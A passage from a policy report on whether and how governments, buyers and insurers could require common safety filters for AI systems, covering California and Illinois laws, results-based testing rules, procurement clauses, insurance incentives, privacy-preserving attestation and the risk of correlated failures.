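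### Audits without filters in the United States

US states have concentrated on paperwork, incident reports and audits. None of the main duties in the recent American measures requires running a filter, gateway or monitor.

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, creates "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks of AI systems. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing them. No company has to hire one or undergo an audit. A press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

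An earlier version of the bill would have done more to create a common standard. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, it would have set up a commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems. Under the enacted law, each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two verifiers could test the same filter and report figures that aren't comparable. The agency must still align its criteria with existing standards where practicable. It must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, and such a group could agree on a shared test.

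SB 813 may still affect behaviour through the courts. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the legal benefit is modest. In the earlier adoption model, if these standards favoured the shared layer and the benefit were worth 1, another company would join once 40% of companies had, down from 50%.

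A companion law regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only auditors on a public state register may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. They can't audit a company if a financial interest in it would impair their independence, and the public can report misconduct. This should make audits more trustworthy, but it doesn't require anyone to add a safety layer to a model.

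Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Annual audits begin a year later for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the other main duties as publishing a safety framework and transparency reports, reporting serious incidents and registering with the state. A developer could include a filter in its framework, and the auditor might then check that the filter is running, but another developer's framework could rely on something else.

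The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to any frontier developer whose models people in those states can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have created a de facto national standard.

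That is a fair description of the legal duties, but it covers only regulatory interoperability. The laws also reach few companies. The threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, and only a handful of models exceed it, though Crowell & Moring cite a projection that about 30 will by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A hospital or bank would not become a frontier developer by building a product on someone else's model.

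Congress may replace this arrangement. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, would combine independent audits with a uniform national standard, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The standard would again make companies' duties uniform.

The federal government has so far asked for access to models rather than a common safety layer. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the June order asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Government access doesn't help outsiders if the review process stays secret. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the voluntary framework behind these reviews.

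On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describes it as voluntary. A company could honour it without changing its filters. Ansari rates industry self-regulation as the weakest of four ways to govern AI in use, because only one of twenty mechanisms becomes a primary lever under it, compared with seven under national law. But Ansari assumes no independent certification, so the accord could be more effective than this rating suggests if its auditors are independent and publish their findings.

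### Can one rule cover four different filters?

Ansari argues that lawmakers would have to rewrite a rule on output filtering for each provider's architecture. Suppose a law required providers to set their filters to block dangerous content rated "medium and above". Google has such a setting, but Amazon lets customers set the thresholds and Anthropic shows none. OpenAI's endpoint blocks nothing, so the duty would have to fall on OpenAI's customers. The law would need four versions, and a revision whenever one of the companies changed its product.

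A rule about results avoids most of this. Suppose the law instead allowed an assistant to give harmful answers to at most 2% of a regulator's test requests and to refuse at most 1% of harmless ones. The tester would send the requests and read the replies, and it wouldn't matter how the product produced them.

A result rule also has difficulties. OpenAI's customers decide what to do with the scores, so the regulator would have to test finished products, which could mean testing thousands of deployers instead of four providers. The rule would also have to be paired with an access rule that permits testers to send large numbers of harmful requests, because otherwise the provider might close their accounts.

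The regulator would also have to define a miss. Under a 2% limit on misses, GPT-5.5 would pass Yang's tests at 1.4% if sending an action to a human counted as a catch, and fail at 9.8% if it didn't. So a rule based on results can apply across different architectures, but it doesn't settle disagreements about what counts as harm or as stopping it.

A developer could also meet the limit through safety training alone. That would suit a rule meant to reduce harmful answers, but it would not create a common layer.

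### Can large buyers do it through contracts?

Governments are also customers, and as buyers they can ask for things that are hard to impose through legislation. Faveri and colleagues describe procurement as one way for governments to shape companies' behaviour through incentives instead of commands.

In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI, including through contract terms on moving data and models to another supplier. Such terms would help the school from the earlier example only a little. It could move its data but would still lose its self-harm thresholds and the counsellor's alerts, because those depended on one provider's categories. An agency with the same problem would need a clause that also covers the safety layer's rules, verdicts and test results.

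The EU's model contract clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in March 2025, come closer to requiring a common layer. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to provide automatic logging, human oversight and robustness, much as the AI Act does. The clauses are voluntary, and public bodies fill in many of the technical details themselves. Two cities could therefore sign the same clauses but specify incompatible logs.

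A buyer can make a difference without covering the whole market. In the adoption model, companies join once more than half of the others use the shared layer. If adoption had stalled at 40% and a government's contracts brought in another 15% of companies, the rest would have reason to follow. This works for tool interfaces or log formats, where companies gain from doing the same as others, but not for harm categories, where the company in the model kept its own rules even when everyone else shared theirs.

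Governments could also choose the wrong standard. A contract that required AARTS or Microsoft's Agent Control Specification today would commit suppliers to a draft or a beta with little outside use, which is close to the mistake Henning saw in CORBA. A more cautious buyer could require suppliers to export their rules and verdicts in a published format and let the buyer run its own test set before each renewal. This would make switching suppliers easier without requiring a particular standard.

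### Would insurers insist on a layer?

An insurer that pays for damage caused by a customer's AI system has a reason to care whether the customer's safety layer works. It could charge less to a company with a tested layer or refuse to cover a company without one.

So far, some insurers have excluded AI harm from their policies rather than offer discounts for safety layers. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI, which insurers can add to general liability policies. A company whose policy has such an exclusion gets no discount for a good filter, because the policy doesn't cover that harm.

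Specialist insurers are starting to fill the gap. In 2025, Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when an AI system performs worse than expected. (One of Faveri's co-authors is Armilla's head of AI policy.) The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has a standard, AIUC-1, that ties insurance to an audit and regular technical tests. Its requirements cover harmful outputs and unsafe tool calls. If many insurers adopted one such standard, it could supply the common test that safety layers lack, but it is too early to say whether they will.

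Insurers also have trouble knowing which safeguards a customer runs. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, a manufacturer. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, a second login check, but after a ransomware attack Travelers found that the check protected the firewall and not the servers. The parties agreed to void the policy. An insurer could easily find that a customer's guard model was installed in shadow mode, where it flags content but doesn't block it.

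Insurers might even resist a common layer, because one failure could affect all their customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss from a filter's failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and the chance of more than 20 is well under 1%. If all the customers run the same filter and a single gap affects them all, the average is still ten claims a year, but the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of 1,000 claims totaling $1 billion. An insurer would therefore prefer that its customers didn't all use the same product, though it would still like them all to take the same test.

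### Surveillance of private queries

People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. A compulsory layer would have to read all these conversations, and a government that could demand the logs would learn a great deal about its citizens. Ansari considers the legal problem closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and thinks it is unsettled whether privacy laws permit monitoring of individual queries.

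False alarms make this worse. In the earlier example of a million requests, if a law made the operator report every flag, the authorities would receive 9,999 harmless requests along with 90 harmful ones. Even after a second check, they would still receive about 500 harmless ones. A law could avoid most of this by requiring the check but not the reports, and by letting operators delete the text soon afterwards.

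That leaves the regulator unable to confirm that the check ran. Privacy-preserving attestation is meant to solve this. The user's request would travel encrypted to a secure area of a processor, which the machine's owner can't look into. A filter with a known digital fingerprint would check the request there. The processor would then sign a statement that this exact filter had run, and the regulator would see the statement but not the request.

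The secure hardware exists, but Ansari estimates that attestation through the ordinary model interface is roughly two to three years away. Certificates for each individual answer would need another five to ten years of research. Alternatively, zero-knowledge proofs would let a provider prove mathematically that it had run a particular computation without revealing the input, but producing them for the largest models takes orders of magnitude too much computing to be practical.

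Attestation is also limited because it can show that a particular filter ran, but not how well it works. A filter that misses 10% of harmful requests can still pass attestation. Until attestation is ready, a government that wants proof of filtering has to rely on inspectors, auditors or logs, all of which expose more of what people wrote.

### Control over speech

A government that decides what a compulsory filter must block can use it against its critics. The Chinese document gives grounds for this worry, since its first group of risks is about political content. A filter also removes an answer before anyone else can see it and object.

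In the United States, the constitutional limits that Keller described for social media would probably also make it hard to impose a broad duty to filter lawful answers. The government can avoid some of those limits when it acts as a buyer. A December 2025 budget office memorandum requires federal contracts for language models to include terms on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Those terms apply to what the government buys, but they could also affect other customers, because a developer may not want to maintain a separate model for the government.

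The best reply is to keep the legal requirement narrow. A duty to check whether an agent may transfer money or delete a database restricts actions and barely affects what anyone can read or write. A duty to stop detailed help with biological weapons restricts speech, but very little of it. A general duty to block "harmful" content would be much harder to defend, because whoever was in office would decide what counts as harmful.

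Borders complicate even a narrow rule. As Ansari notes, a person in one country may send a question to a company based in a second, which answers it from a data centre in a third. If each government prescribes its own filters, the company may have to apply the strictest requirements from all three to everyone or run a different layer for each country.

### One shared failure, and the cost to small firms

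If a law made everyone use the same filter, an attacker who found a gap could use it everywhere, and a faulty update could stop everyone's traffic at once. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues propose in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AI agents should reach outside data only through vetted gateways. But they want several layers of defence around such agents, and expect these to be robust only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. A law that prescribed one product for everyone would make correlated failures more likely.

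Lawmakers can reduce this danger by standardising the interface and leaving the choice of filter open. A hospital and a bank could then use different guard models behind the same interface, and either could replace its guard model after a failure. Some risk would remain because shared interface software could have a flaw of its own.

The cost of compliance means a uniform duty would also favour large companies. If staff, tests and audits cost $300,000 a year, that would be 15% of revenue for a company that earns $2 million and 0.06% for one that earns $500 million. The duty might therefore leave fewer of the independent suppliers that a healthy market for safety layers needs.

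Illinois deals with this by requiring audits only of the largest developers. That is sensible for rules about frontier models but less so for a compulsory layer, since a small company's agent can also delete a patient's records. The alternative is to let small firms meet the duty through a layer run by their cloud platform. This would cost them far less than building their own and probably work better, but it would also make them more dependent on the platform.
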